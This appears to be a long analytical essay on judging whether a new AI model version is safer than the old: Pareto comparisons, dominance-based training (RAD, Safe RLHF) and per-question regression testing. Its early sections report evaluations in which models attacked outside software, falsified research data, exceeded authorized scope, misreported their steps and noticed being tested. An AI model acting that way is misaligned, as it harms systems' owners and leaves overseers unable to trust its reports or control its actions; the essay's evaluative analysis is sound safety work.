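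Outside evaluations also favor Astra, so lenient grading by the company can't be the whole explanation. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs of a simulated research task, while Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. AISI itself found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research.

A model can improve on most kinds of forbidden action and get worse on one, and this may be partly because the testers made some prohibitions clearer than others. The blocked commands and refused requests were explicit barriers, while AISI's original instructions didn't mention internet access. Astra's attack rate fell sharply once the instructions mentioned it. But Astra also didn't use the planted shortcut, which was forbidden even though no explicit rule covered it. It may have learned from training not to cheat on an exercise without learning that other people's software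 is off limits.

Ability probably matters too. AISI's headline rate counts completed attacks, and Astra is a far better hacker than Sol. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that on a later AISI test, a simulated company network, GPT-6 Astra solved every run that it finished and Sol solved none. If two models start the same number of attacks, the more capable one will complete more of them. Some of Sol's apparent restraint could therefore be lack of skill, although completed attacks are what matter to the software's owner.

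Awareness of being tested could distort both sets of results, in opposite directions. A model that suspects it is in a simulation may attack because nothing seems to be at stake, or behave well because somebody is watching. AISI names this as the main limitation of its experiment. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Even if Astra attacked only when it believed its targets were fake, that would not be very reassuring, because AISI notes that other companies' models had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before they attacked.

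OpenAI had AISI's results for Astra before release and published them in the system card, without rates for the earlier models. If the comparison with Sol had included completed attacks on outside targets as a metric, Astra would have failed the Pareto test even without counting monitorability.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day AISI published its comparison, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorization or on how it reported its work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model could continue a task without asking the user and sometimes turned to outside tools when that was unsafe.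 It was also less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had taken, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026).

But GPT-6.1 Astra was better at complex tasks and less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's word for taking shortcuts to an easy answer. Jain described a trade-off between laziness and scope. A model that gives up at the first obstacle rarely exceeds its authority, but one that persists is more likely to find an unauthorized way around it. This resembles the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. GPT-6 Astra had improved at both refusing and helping, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra became less lazy but worse at staying within scope.

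Neither version Pareto-dominates the other if the comparison includes laziness and complex tasks. GPT-6 Astra dominates if only scope and honest reporting count, which makes the decision easy. Jain treated laziness as part of the decision, and a model that skips half of a security review may do real harm. A developer could still defend leaving laziness out of a safety comparison, since an unfinished task is usually an inconvenience.

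A rule of keeping the deployed version whenever the candidate fails to dominate it would have led to the same decision. OpenAI can't have been following that rule consistently, because it had released Sol, which took more severe actions than GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra, which was less monitorable than Sol. Jain's word "bar" suggests a minimum standard, but the statement gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how far below the bar GPT-6.1 Astra fell or whether GPT-6 Astra was above it. Other considerations may also have played a part. On the same day, OpenAI apologized for its agents' intrusion into Australian government websites.

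OpenAI said it would look for the cause of the regression and keep working on the model. The next Astra it released was GPT-6.2. Its proper baseline is GPT-6 Astra, because GPT-6.1 Astra was never released.

### Minimum standards, vetoes and weighted sums

When neither version dominates, the developer needs another rule for choosing between them. These invented results have the same pattern as GPT-6.1 Astra's.

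| Per 1,000 tasks | Deployed | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Actions outside the authorized scope | 4 | 7 |
| Misleading reports | 10 | 16 |
| Tasks given up too early | 120 | 80 |

A weighted sum multiplies each figure by a weight for how bad that kind of failure is and adds the results, so a lower score is better. If all three kinds count equally, the candidate wins with 103 against the deployed version's 134. If an action outside the scope or a misleading report is as bad as five abandoned tasks, the deployed version narrowly wins, 190 to 195. The two versions tie when either failure is as bad as about 4.4 abandoned tasks. A version that Pareto-dominates wins under any positive weights, so the developer has to defend its choice of weights only when neither version dominates.

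A minimum standard rejects the candidate if M_k(new) > L_k, where L_k is the limit on metric k, even if the candidate improves on other metrics. With a limit of five actions outside the scope per 1,000 tasks, this candidate fails. A veto on regressions compares the candidate with the deployed version instead, and rejects it if M_k(new) > M_k(old) + v_k, where v_k is the largest acceptable increase. With v_k set at two, the candidate also fails, because it takes three more such actions per 1,000 tasks than the deployed version.

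The two rules can conflict. Suppose the limit is 10 actions, and the deployed version took 12 while the candidate took 11. The candidate would fail the minimum standard, and the worse version would stay in service. A developer that applies a minimum standard to candidates should therefore apply it to the deployed version too, and be prepared to withdraw that version if it fails.

The main objection to a weighted sum is that a large enough gain can offset any loss. Under the five-to-one weights, a version of the candidate that never gave up on a task would score 115 and easily beat the deployed version, even with the same rise in unauthorized actions. Many people would reject that trade-off if the actions included deleting customers' data. Vetoes prevent it, but a loss just inside the limit doesn't count against the candidate at all, while a slightly larger one rules it out whatever its benefits.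 The obvious compromise is to apply vetoes to a few serious metrics and choose among the remaining candidates by a weighted sum.

OpenAI has promised something like a minimum standard for monitorability. It says it will not accept further decline beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour in tests carries over to new situations. It hasn't disclosed the limit, so it could change it after seeing the test results. A limit published before testing can stop a release that the developer wants to make.

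### More metrics, fewer Pareto improvements

Adding a metric can reveal a regression, but it can't make a candidate Pareto-dominant if it is already worse on another metric. Suppose a candidate is a real improvement and has a 90% chance of doing no worse on each metric, independently of the others. Its chance of doing no worse on all of them is 81% with two metrics, 43% with eight and 12% with twenty. Real metrics tend to rise and fall together, so the chance falls more slowly, but it still falls. A developer who wants to announce a Pareto improvement therefore has an incentive to test on fewer metrics.

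An example in the system card shows how strict the test becomes. OpenAI had its models work in simulated offices, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and counted seven kinds of bad outcome. It ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, which consists of instructions on when to stop and ask the user.

| Bad outcome | Sol without | Sol with | Astra without | Astra with |
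|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaks of private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorized messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Circumvented restrictions | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
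| Overall rate | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

With the policy on, Astra is at least as good as Sol in every row and better in most, so it Pareto-dominates Sol on these metrics. Adding the policy to Sol prevents more than half of the bad outcomes, including about four fifths of the unauthorized transactions, but it is not a Pareto improvement because service disruption rises from 0.8% to 1.0%. Adding it to Astra is not one either, because service disruption and leaks both rise. Hardly anyone would leave the policy out because of these increases, which are small and may be due to chance.

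One reply is to group the metrics. If OpenAI averaged service disruption with destructive action, Sol's figure for the pair would fall from 1.85% to 0.5%, and adding the policy would pass. But a group average is a weighted sum and has all the same trade-offs, and anyone who sees only the average will miss the rise in service disruption. Grouping is easiest to defend when the metrics measure nearly the same harm to the same people. Monitorability and needless refusals have too little in common for their average to mean much.

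The other reply is to keep the metrics separate and tolerate small losses. With a tolerance of half a percentage point on each metric, adding the policy passes for both models, and the rise in disruption stays visible. But this no longer guarantees that nothing got worse, because a single release could worsen twenty metrics by just under the tolerance each in exchange for a gain on one.

The tolerance should also differ between metrics, as a non-inferiority margin does. If OpenAI allowed an increase of half a percentage point for severe actions in coding work, the rate could rise from 0.063% to 0.563%, about nine times as high, and Astra's successor would still pass.

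## Training a model to have a better distribution of harm

In the updates described so far, OpenAI compared each model's harm with the old version's after training it. A developer can also build the comparison into the training, as Chittepu and colleagues do with Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), a method published in March 2026. RAD is meant to produce a model whose distribution of harm stochastically dominates that of the model it started from. In their experiment, the model trained with the best variant of RAD gave fewer unsafe replies than the one trained with the standard method. But RAD's training rule doesn't require dominance, and in one respect it is weaker than the rule it replaces.

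### Safe RLHF and its limit on average harm

RAD modifies a method from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Crowdworkers compared replies to the same prompt, judging separately which was more helpful and which was more harmful, and labelled each reply safe or unsafe. Dai and colleagues used the helpfulness judgements to train a reward model, which predicts how helpful people would find a reply. They used the harmfulness judgements and the safety labels to train a cost model, which gives each reply a harm score called its cost. A cost above zero means the reply is unsafe.

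The original goal of Safe RLHF was the highest possible average reward with no reply having a cost above zero. A language model can give far too many different replies for anyone to guarantee this, so Safe RLHF limits the average cost instead. In training, each reply's score is in effect its reward minus λ times its cost. The training program raises λ when the average cost is over the limit, which penalizes harm more heavily, and lowers λ when the average is under the limit, which gives helpfulness more weight. After three rounds of this, the share of replies that crowdworkers labelled harmful had fallen from 53% to 2.5%.

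A limit on average harm still lets very safe replies offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model's replies to two prompts get harm scores of −10 and 5, where a score above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model is within a limit of zero although half of its replies are unsafe. They also tested a real model that was already within the limit although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Training it further under the average limit did not make it safer.

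### From ranking models to training them

By then, researchers had begun to compare language models by their whole distribution of scores. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* ranked 12 models on 5,000 instructions, combining eight automatic metrics into one score per reply. Leaderboards often use the mean win rate, which measures how often a model beats the others but not how badly it loses. Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate but close to last in the rankings based on stochastic dominance. The paper also ranked five models by the toxicity of their replies to about 20,000 prompts. MPT-30B ranked as the least toxic, and the larger Llama 2 models ranked worse than the smaller ones.

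Several of them then used dominance for training. In *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) took a set of good answers and a set of bad ones, and trained a model so that the rewards of the good answers would stochastically dominate those of the bad. RAD applies the same mathematics to harm, but compares two models instead of two sets of answers.

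### Quantile gaps

RAD compares the models at each quantile of cost. Q(q) is the cost that a share q of the replies do not exceed. If Q(0.9) is 6, for example, nine tenths of the replies have a cost of 6 or less. The new model stochastically dominates the reference model it started from if its Q(q) is no higher at any q and lower at some.

The differences add up to two totals:

gain = ∫ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq

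loss = ∫ max(Q_new(q) − Q_ref(q), 0) dq

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The gain counts only the quantiles at which the new model is better, and the loss only those at which it is worse. For candidate 3 in the ten-prompt example, the gain is 1.9 points and the loss is 0.1, as calculated earlier. The gain minus the loss equals the fall in average harm. A dominant model has a loss of zero.

Like Safe RLHF, RAD maximizes average reward, but instead of limiting average cost, it requires the gain to be at least κ, a number chosen in advance.

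### Optimal transport and the training loop

Training a model on the gain requires working out how the gain would change if each cost changed slightly. Chittepu and colleagues do this with optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total effort. Each reply from the new model is paired with one from the reference model. A pair's score is the number of points by which the new reply's cost is lower, or zero if it isn't lower. The gain equals the smallest average score that any pairing can achieve, and pairing the replies by cost rank, lowest with lowest, achieves it.

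The best pairing can change abruptly when two costs change order, which makes it awkward to train on. RAD therefore lets each reply be partly paired with several others and slightly favours spreading the pairing out. This gives a close, smoothly changing approximation of the gain. Sinkhorn's algorithm calculates it by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of a table of pairs until they have the right totals.

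Each round of training then works roughly as follows.

1. The model writes two replies to each prompt in a batch, and the reward and cost models score them.
2. The program pools the costs from all the prompts, sorts them, and compares their quantiles with the reference model's.
3. Each reply gets its reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the reference model, plus λ times a safety bonus. Apart from the smoothing, the bonus is the share of quantiles that are at or above the reply's cost and at which the new model already beats the reference. A cheaper reply therefore never gets a smaller bonus than a more expensive one.
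4. The program makes the better-scoring reply to each prompt more likely and the other less likely.
5. If the gain is below κ, λ rises. If the gain is above κ, λ falls.

### Giving more weight to the worst replies

A developer may care more about severe harm than about small differences between harmless replies. RAD can therefore multiply the gap at each quantile by a weight. These weights correspond to spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of the quantiles:

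ρ(X) = ∫ w(q)·Q(q) dq

The weights add up to 1 and never decrease as q rises, so a worse reply never counts for less than a better one. Equal weights give the ordinary average. The linear version uses w(q) = 2q.

The best-known tail measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst share of outcomes. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, gives the form for costs, where ε is the share:

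CVaR = (1/ε) ∫ Q(q) dq, with q running from 1 − ε to 1

Plain value at risk is the single quantile Q(1 − ε). It is not a spectral measure because its weight drops back to zero for the very worst outcomes. RAD can use it all the same. The ten-prompt example gives these values:

| Measure | Deployed | Candidate 1 | Candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Value at risk, Q(0.9) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
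| CVaR, worst fifth | 7.5 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Linear spectral measure | 4.24 | 3.81 | 1.90 |

Candidate 3 looks perfect by value at risk because that measure leaves out its one harmful reply. It is better than the deployed version on the worst fifth of replies but worse on the worst tenth. A developer who wants to protect users from the most severe replies therefore has to decide how small a share of replies to compare.

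*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* preferred second-order stochastic dominance, which avoids this choice by requiring CVaR to be no worse for any share. Candidate 3 fails that test because of the worst tenth.

### Fewer unsafe replies, but a worse average

Chittepu and colleagues tested RAD on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model with about three billion parameters. They first trained it to follow instructions, and used the result as the reference model. The human judgements and test prompts came from *BeaverTails* (2023), a public dataset with separate ratings for helpfulness and harm. They trained seven versions of RAD with different weights, each three times from different random seeds.

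The cost model classified 55% of the reference model's replies as safe, and Safe RLHF raised this to 93%. The next table compares the RAD variants with Safe RLHF. In the two middle columns, a positive number means RAD did better. The last column gives wins, ties and losses on HarmBench, a separate set of prompts written to provoke harmful replies.

| Weights | Safe replies | Advantage in average cost | Advantage on the variant's own measure | HarmBench: win / tie / loss, % |
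|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.92 ± 0.05 | +7.92 ± 11.23 | +7.92 ± 11.23 | 38.0 / 22.2 / 39.8 |
| Value at risk | 0.88 ± 0.10 | −66.06 ± 46.66 | −2.95 ± 10.93 | 39.6 / 28.6 / 31.8 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 0.97 ± 0.00 | −12.54 ± 2.80 | +56.61 ± 10.39 | 28.6 / 46.5 / 24.9 |
| Linear | 0.94 ± 0.03 | −7.33 ± 7.63 | −0.49 ± 11.59 | 34.2 / 37.0 / 28.9 |
| Wang | 0.96 ± 0.00 | +5.74 ± 5.00 | +27.91 ± 14.99 | 24.7 / 49.7 / 25.5 |
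| Power | 0.96 ± 0.01 | −3.50 ± 6.34 | +9.45 ± 8.67 | 30.4 / 48.9 / 20.7 |
| Exponential | 0.96 ± 0.01 | +8.18 ± 11.04 | +22.16 ± 10.04 | 28.0 / 52.2 / 19.9 |

The paper describes the RAD models as consistently safer than both baselines, but two of the seven have a lower share of safe replies than Safe RLHF. The CVaR variant did best, cutting unsafe replies from 7% to 3%. It also did much better on the worst tenth of replies, but its average cost was 12.54 higher than Safe RLHF's. These units are arbitrary, but Safe RLHF's average cost was 138.51 lower than the reference model's, so the CVaR variant kept about nine tenths of that improvement.

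A model can give fewer unsafe replies and still have a worse average, because the average also improves when safe replies become even safer. If one polite refusal has a cost score of −15 and another −5, getting the second would harm few users, so the loss may not matter much. But it means that neither model dominates the other, because a dominant model would be at least as good both on average and on the worst tenth. The CVaR variant also scored lower than Safe RLHF on the reward model's measure of helpfulness. The Wang, power and exponential variants roughly matched Safe RLHF on helpfulness and still gave safe replies 96% of the time, so they may be the better choice for a general assistant.

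The uniform variant is the closest to plain stochastic dominance, and it showed no clear advantage over Safe RLHF. That suggests the improvement came from the extra weight on bad replies, which a training method can add without using dominance. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), which works with CVaR directly, describes a 2024 method that trained models on the average of their worst replies. Chittepu and colleagues compared RAD only with Safe RLHF and the reference model, so their results can't separate the effect of dominance from the effect of the extra weight. RAD also uses a simpler learning algorithm than Safe RLHF, which let it run on two graphics processors instead of four but may have affected the results.

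On HarmBench, GPT-4o-mini judged which of two replies was less harmful. Safe RLHF and every RAD variant beat the reference model on at least 67% of prompts. The results of RAD against Safe RLHF were closer. The power and exponential variants won clearly more often than they lost, but the CVaR variant led by less than four points, which is smaller than the variation between its own runs. Win rates also don't measure how severe the remaining failures were.

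### What the training rule guarantees

Requiring a minimum gain does not guarantee dominance, because the rule puts no limit on the loss. Suppose the reference model gives two replies that each have a harm of 5, and the new model's replies have harms of 0 and 20. The gain is 2.5 and the loss is 7.5. The new model passes if κ is 2, although its average harm has doubled from 5 to 10 and its worst reply is four times as harmful.

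With uniform weights, the rule is even weaker than a matching limit on the average. Since the gain equals the fall in the average plus the loss, a model whose average falls by at least κ must also have a gain of at least κ. But a model can have a gain of at least κ without its average falling that much, as the example with 0 and 20 shows. Chittepu and colleagues matched the two limits in their experiment, so any model that met Safe RLHF's limit would also have met uniform RAD's. For the same reason, the weighted rule is weaker than a direct limit on the corresponding risk measure.

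Their corollary guarantees that the chosen risk measure falls by at least κ minus the weighted loss, so it guarantees a fall of at least κ only if the loss is zero. They write that the loss typically approaches zero near the end of training, but their results give only the gain minus the loss, so a reader can't check how small the loss became.

The training bonus does little to reduce the loss directly. Suppose a model has candidate 3's scores and the reference model has the deployed version's. The new model is better at seven of the ten ranks, and its harm score at each of those is 0. A reply that scores 0 therefore gets a bonus of 0.7, while replies that score 5 or 10 get none, so the bonus doesn't reward reducing a reply's harm from 10 to 5. A rule that enforced dominance would limit the loss, ideally to zero, and could also require a minimum gain.

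RAD pools the costs from all prompts before sorting them, so even a loss of zero wouldn't protect any particular prompt. Peng and colleagues keep the prompts separate and replace each cost with max(cost, 0), so a safe reply can't offset an unsafe one. In their example, costs of −10 and 5 become 0 and 5, which raises the average from −2.5 to 2.5, and the model now fails. Their method left fewer unsafe replies than a limit on the average cost did. In theory it is equivalent to requiring every reply to be safe, but in practice they expect safe replies on nearly all prompts.

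*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps the average limit because a rule for every reply would make training brittle by tying it to the worst violation. Peng and colleagues' rule also sets an absolute standard, so a reply can get worse as long as it stays safe. To train for per-case dominance, a developer would have to penalize max(h_new(i) − h_old(i), 0) on each prompt i. Estimating that penalty takes many replies to the same prompt from both models, whereas RAD draws only two per prompt from the model in training.

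*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead leaves the trained model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model writes its reply. A developer could then change how cautious a system is without retraining it, but the new safety policy would still need its own comparison.

### The cost model as trainer and judge

All of these guarantees concern the cost model's scores, which are sometimes wrong. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the cost models agreed with people about which of two replies was more harmful 70% to 76% of the time, and about whether a reply was safe 85% to 96% of the time. The people agreed with each other on safety only about two thirds of the time. If a cost model gives a dangerous reply a low cost, that reply is sorted among the good ones, and putting more weight on the worst replies won't help.

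Chittepu and colleagues used the same cost model to train the models and to count their safe replies. A model trained this way may learn to exploit the cost model's errors, so its score can rise faster than its real safety. Safe RLHF has the same advantage in this test, so the comparison between the methods is more reliable than the absolute figures. HarmBench is a better check because neither the training nor the cost model used it.

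Pooling the prompts is also difficult because comparisons between two replies to the same prompt don't show how harmful those replies are relative to replies to other prompts. A cost model could add 50 points to every reply to a medical prompt and predict all of these comparisons equally well. The safe and unsafe labels in Safe RLHF help by making zero the boundary between safe and unsafe replies. Chittepu and colleagues say they followed the same procedure, but their formula for training the cost model uses only the comparisons. If they left the labels out, a sorted list of costs from different prompts would be hard to interpret.

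### Testing whether one model dominates another

A model trained with RAD may have lower counts than the old model at every threshold in a sample and still not dominate it, because the true distributions may cross. Davidson and Duclos (2008), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, distinguish two ways to test for dominance. Most earlier studies assumed dominance and looked for evidence against it. Such a test can show that dominance fails, but a small sample may not reveal the failure. The alternative is to assume that dominance does not hold and require strong evidence that it does, much as a non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the candidate.

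For the second kind of test, the tester calculates a t statistic at each threshold. With n replies from each version, and S for the share above the threshold, it is

t = (S_old − S_new) / √[(S_old(1 − S_old) + S_new(1 − S_new)) / n]

The tester concludes that the new version dominates only if the smallest of these values is above the critical value, which is 1.645 at the 5% level. This needs no correction for the number of thresholds, because the new version must pass at every one of them. Here is an invented example with 1,000 replies from each version:

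| Harm score above | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 200 | 80 | 10 | 1 |
| New version | 150 | 50 | 4 | 0 |
| t | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The new version has fewer replies above every threshold, but the evidence is too weak at the top two thresholds. With ten times as many replies in the same proportions, all four values would be above 3.

But if harm scores can take any value, more data never solves the problem. There is always a threshold that only the worst reply exceeds, and at that threshold t is about 1 however large the sample. Davidson and Duclos conclude that nobody can establish dominance over the whole range of a continuous scale. In *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement*, Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues (2016) reach the same conclusion and explain that tiny changes in the tails can create or destroy dominance.

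A scale with a few fixed levels makes the test possible, but only if enough replies reach the top level. If the new version has no replies at that level, the old one needs at least three for t to pass 1.645. The formula for t is unreliable for such small numbers, and a one-sided Fisher's exact test would require five.

Davidson and Duclos recommend testing for restricted dominance, which covers only a chosen range of thresholds. In the invented example, a tester could claim dominance for thresholds from 0 to 2. Davidson and Duclos note that in poverty research there is an ethical case for ignoring differences at the extreme, since everyone below some very low income is in desperate need. The argument is much weaker for AI harm, because a safety test should distinguish a reply that helps someone poison one person from a reply that helps someone poison a city, even though both may count as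 "severe".

Another option is to test for "almost" dominance. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues measure the share of quantiles at which the new distribution is worse. In their example with two bell curves, the new treatment has the better average but is worse at 25% of quantiles. For candidate 3, the share is 10%. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* instead squares the gaps between the distributions and divides the total where the new distribution is worse by the total overall. Candidate 3's ratio is 1/72, or 1.4%, well below the smallest positive tolerance in that paper, 8%. By that standard it almost dominates the deployed version, although its worst reply is worse than any the deployed version produced. Both measures treat a violation at the top of the distribution like one anywhere else, which is a serious flaw when the top contains the most dangerous replies.

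### Rare failures

Ordinary safety tests seldom sample enough replies to find rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 plainly harmful requests. When each model gave its single most likely reply, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 replies per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Llama looked safer than Qwen in small samples, but the order reversed after about 1,000 replies per request.

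Comparing two versions is even harder. Suppose one in 100,000 of the old version's replies is catastrophic, and the new version halves that rate. A tester would need about 3.7 million replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% level.

Training has the same problem. In the CVaR variant of RAD, a bad reply that occurs once in 10,000 replies makes up only a thousandth of the worst tenth, so more common bad replies largely determine what the model learns. Using a smaller share would focus training on rarer failures but leave fewer examples to learn from. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that ordinary sampling for CVaR throws away every reply outside the worst share, which is 999 of every 1,000 when that share is 0.1%. Its method samples low-reward replies more often,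 so the model gets more training on its rare failures. The method still depends on a reward model that recognizes those failures.

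## Llama and Qwen updates examined question by question

RAD sorts the harm scores from all prompts together, so its results can't show whether the replies to any particular prompt got worse. To find out, a tester has to run both versions several times on each prompt and compare them one prompt at a time. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, did this for two updates of small open models, from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. Both updates raised the average score, but by Cacioli's count each new model did worse than the old one on more than one question in ten. Cacioli measured correct answers rather than harm, but the same statistics work if harmful replies are counted instead of wrong answers.

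The 2,000 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam-style test, with 500 each on physics, law, psychology and economics. Each of the four models answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 80,000 answers.

| Update | Average score | Reliably improved | No reliable change | Reliably worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 37.0% to 38.6% | 11.0% | 78.7% | 10.3% |
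| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 44.9% to 47.7% | 15.3% | 72.0% | 12.7% |

The average rose because gains on some questions outweighed losses on others, and both were much larger than the net gain. Most of the unchanged questions were ones that both versions always got right or always got wrong. Excluding those leaves 652 questions for Qwen, of which 47% improved and 39% worsened.

The losses varied by subject. Llama 3.1 gained in economics, law and psychology, but in physics only 66 questions improved for every 100 that worsened. Qwen 3 gained in physics but lost in law, where 80 improved for every 100 that worsened. A law firm that switched to Qwen 3 for its higher average would have got a model that was worse at law. Most of the questions that changed for Llama did not change for Qwen, so a few badly written questions can't explain the pattern.

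### The Reliable Change Index

If a model gets a question right five times out of ten and its successor gets it right seven times, the difference may be luck. To separate luck from real change, Cacioli uses the Reliable Change Index, which Jacobson and Truax introduced in 1991 to judge whether a therapy patient's score had changed by more than the measurement error. For question i,

RCI(i) = (p_new(i) − p_old(i)) / S_diff

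S_diff = √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²)

SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

p(i) is the share of the ten answers that were correct, and SD is the spread of p across all questions. The reliability, r, measures how consistent the scores are. Cacioli estimated it by repeatedly splitting each question's ten answers in half and checking how closely the two sets of scores agreed. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, a cut-off that should flag only 5% of questions when nothing has changed.

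The two Llama models have SEMs of 0.058 and 0.062, so S_diff is 0.085. A question that went from 5/10 to 7/10 has an index of 0.2 / 0.085 = 2.35, which is a reliable improvement. Any change above 0.167 counts as reliable, so a change of two answers out of ten is enough.

This threshold is far too low for such a question. If the true chance of a right answer is 50%, the share of right answers in ten tries has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or 0.16. The difference between two such shares has a standard error of 0.22, which is larger than a change of 0.2. If a tester compared a model with itself on this question, using two runs of ten tries, the number of right answers would differ by two or more in about half of such comparisons, by three or more in 26%, and by five or more in 4%.

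The threshold is so low because every question uses the same S_diff. The model always gets many questions right or always gets them wrong, and these noise-free questions pull the average noise well below the level for questions with accuracy near 50%. Cacioli acknowledges this simplification but considers it conservative, because using separate values for easy and hard questions flagged even more changes. For questions near 50%, however, the single value flags changes too readily.

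### How many of the changes are real

Cacioli's percentages for Llama give two different totals of changed questions, 426 for the full set and 591 for the 952 questions left after the exclusions. The totals should match, because the excluded questions hadn't changed. They differ most likely because the first count used a threshold just above 0.2 and so left out changes of exactly two answers. If so, the question that went from 5/10 to 7/10 counts as reliable only in the larger total.

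To check for chance, Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and recounted. Qwen's 306 improvements exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled counts, which was 299, but its 254 deteriorations did not. The shuffling probably tested only whether one direction of change was unusually common, so it doesn't show that the deteriorations were noise. If each of the 560 changed questions had an even chance of going up or down, the 95th percentile for either direction would be about 299, as reported. Such a shuffle keeps the number of changed questions the same, so it would give the same result even if all 560 changes were real.

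The Llama check also uses mismatched totals. Its limit of 229 applies to a total of 426 changes, but Cacioli compares it with 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, which total 591. The counts for the 426 changes are about 220 and 206, and neither exceeds the limit. A better check would collect another ten answers per question from the old version and count how many questions seem to change even though the version is the same.

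The sizes of the changes are better evidence. Among Qwen's reliably changed questions, the median change was nine answers out of ten, which noise would almost never produce. Llama's median was five out of ten, which is less conclusive, since Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.06 for a fall from 9/10 to 4/10. Most of Qwen's regressions are therefore real, so Qwen 3 does not dominate Qwen 2.5 case by case. It is uncertain how many of Llama's regressions are real.

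Questions that the old version answered well were much more likely to get worse. Of the 187 questions that Llama 3 got right at least eight times out of ten, 105 worsened and none improved. Of the 454 that it got right at most twice, 163 improved and none worsened. Some of this is unavoidable, because a score of 10/10 cannot rise and some high scores were lucky. A tester who picks cases that the old version handled well will therefore tend to find regressions even if the new version is no worse overall. A test set built from the old version's failures, like OpenAI's difficult prompts, is biased in the new version's favor.

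Cacioli also compared the index with the usual method, which asks each Llama version once at temperature zero. That method flagged 329 changes, of which the index classified 83 (25%) as not reliable. It missed 179 of the 425 changes that the index counted as reliable. These figures depend on the index, which itself mistakes noise for change. The two methods also measure different things. A product that runs at temperature zero gives users the single most likely answer, so they see a change in that answer even if the underlying probabilities barely moved.

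### Negative flips

When each version answers only once, the regressions are negative flips, which a tester can count as a share of all cases or of those the old version got right. Sheng and Lu tested the same Qwen update on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions. The old model got 1,245 right, and the new one got 365 of those wrong, which is 12.2% of all the questions but 29.3% of those the old model got right. The lower figure is more useful for estimating how many requests the update will break, and the higher one for telling existing users how much of what works now will stop working.

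*Positive-Congruent Training*, a study of image classifiers by a team at Amazon, introduced the practice of counting flips as a share of all cases. It compared two copies of one network, trained on the same images from different random starting points. Each copy was right 78.3% of the time, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those disagreements favour each copy, replacing one with the other breaks 5.2% of cases without changing the average accuracy. Retraining therefore causes some negative flips even without any mistake in the new data or design.

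Copying the old model would prevent every flip but also every improvement. The Amazon team's compromise, focal distillation, adds a penalty during training whenever the new model's outputs differ from the old one's. The penalty is six times as large on examples the old model got right. With two networks of the same design, this cut flips from 6.4% to 2.4% of all images, while the error rate rose from 30.3% to 30.5%. Applying the penalty only to examples the old model got right left flips at 5.3%. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks for each version cut flips to 1.7%, but running 16 networks for every request takes a lot of computation.

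Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to language models in *MUSCLE*. Developers commonly leave the main model unchanged and train a small add-on, called an adapter, for each task. When the developer updates the main model, their method trains a "compatibility adapter". For each piece of text, if the adapted model already predicts the right continuation, training pulls it towards the new version. Otherwise, training pulls it towards the old one.

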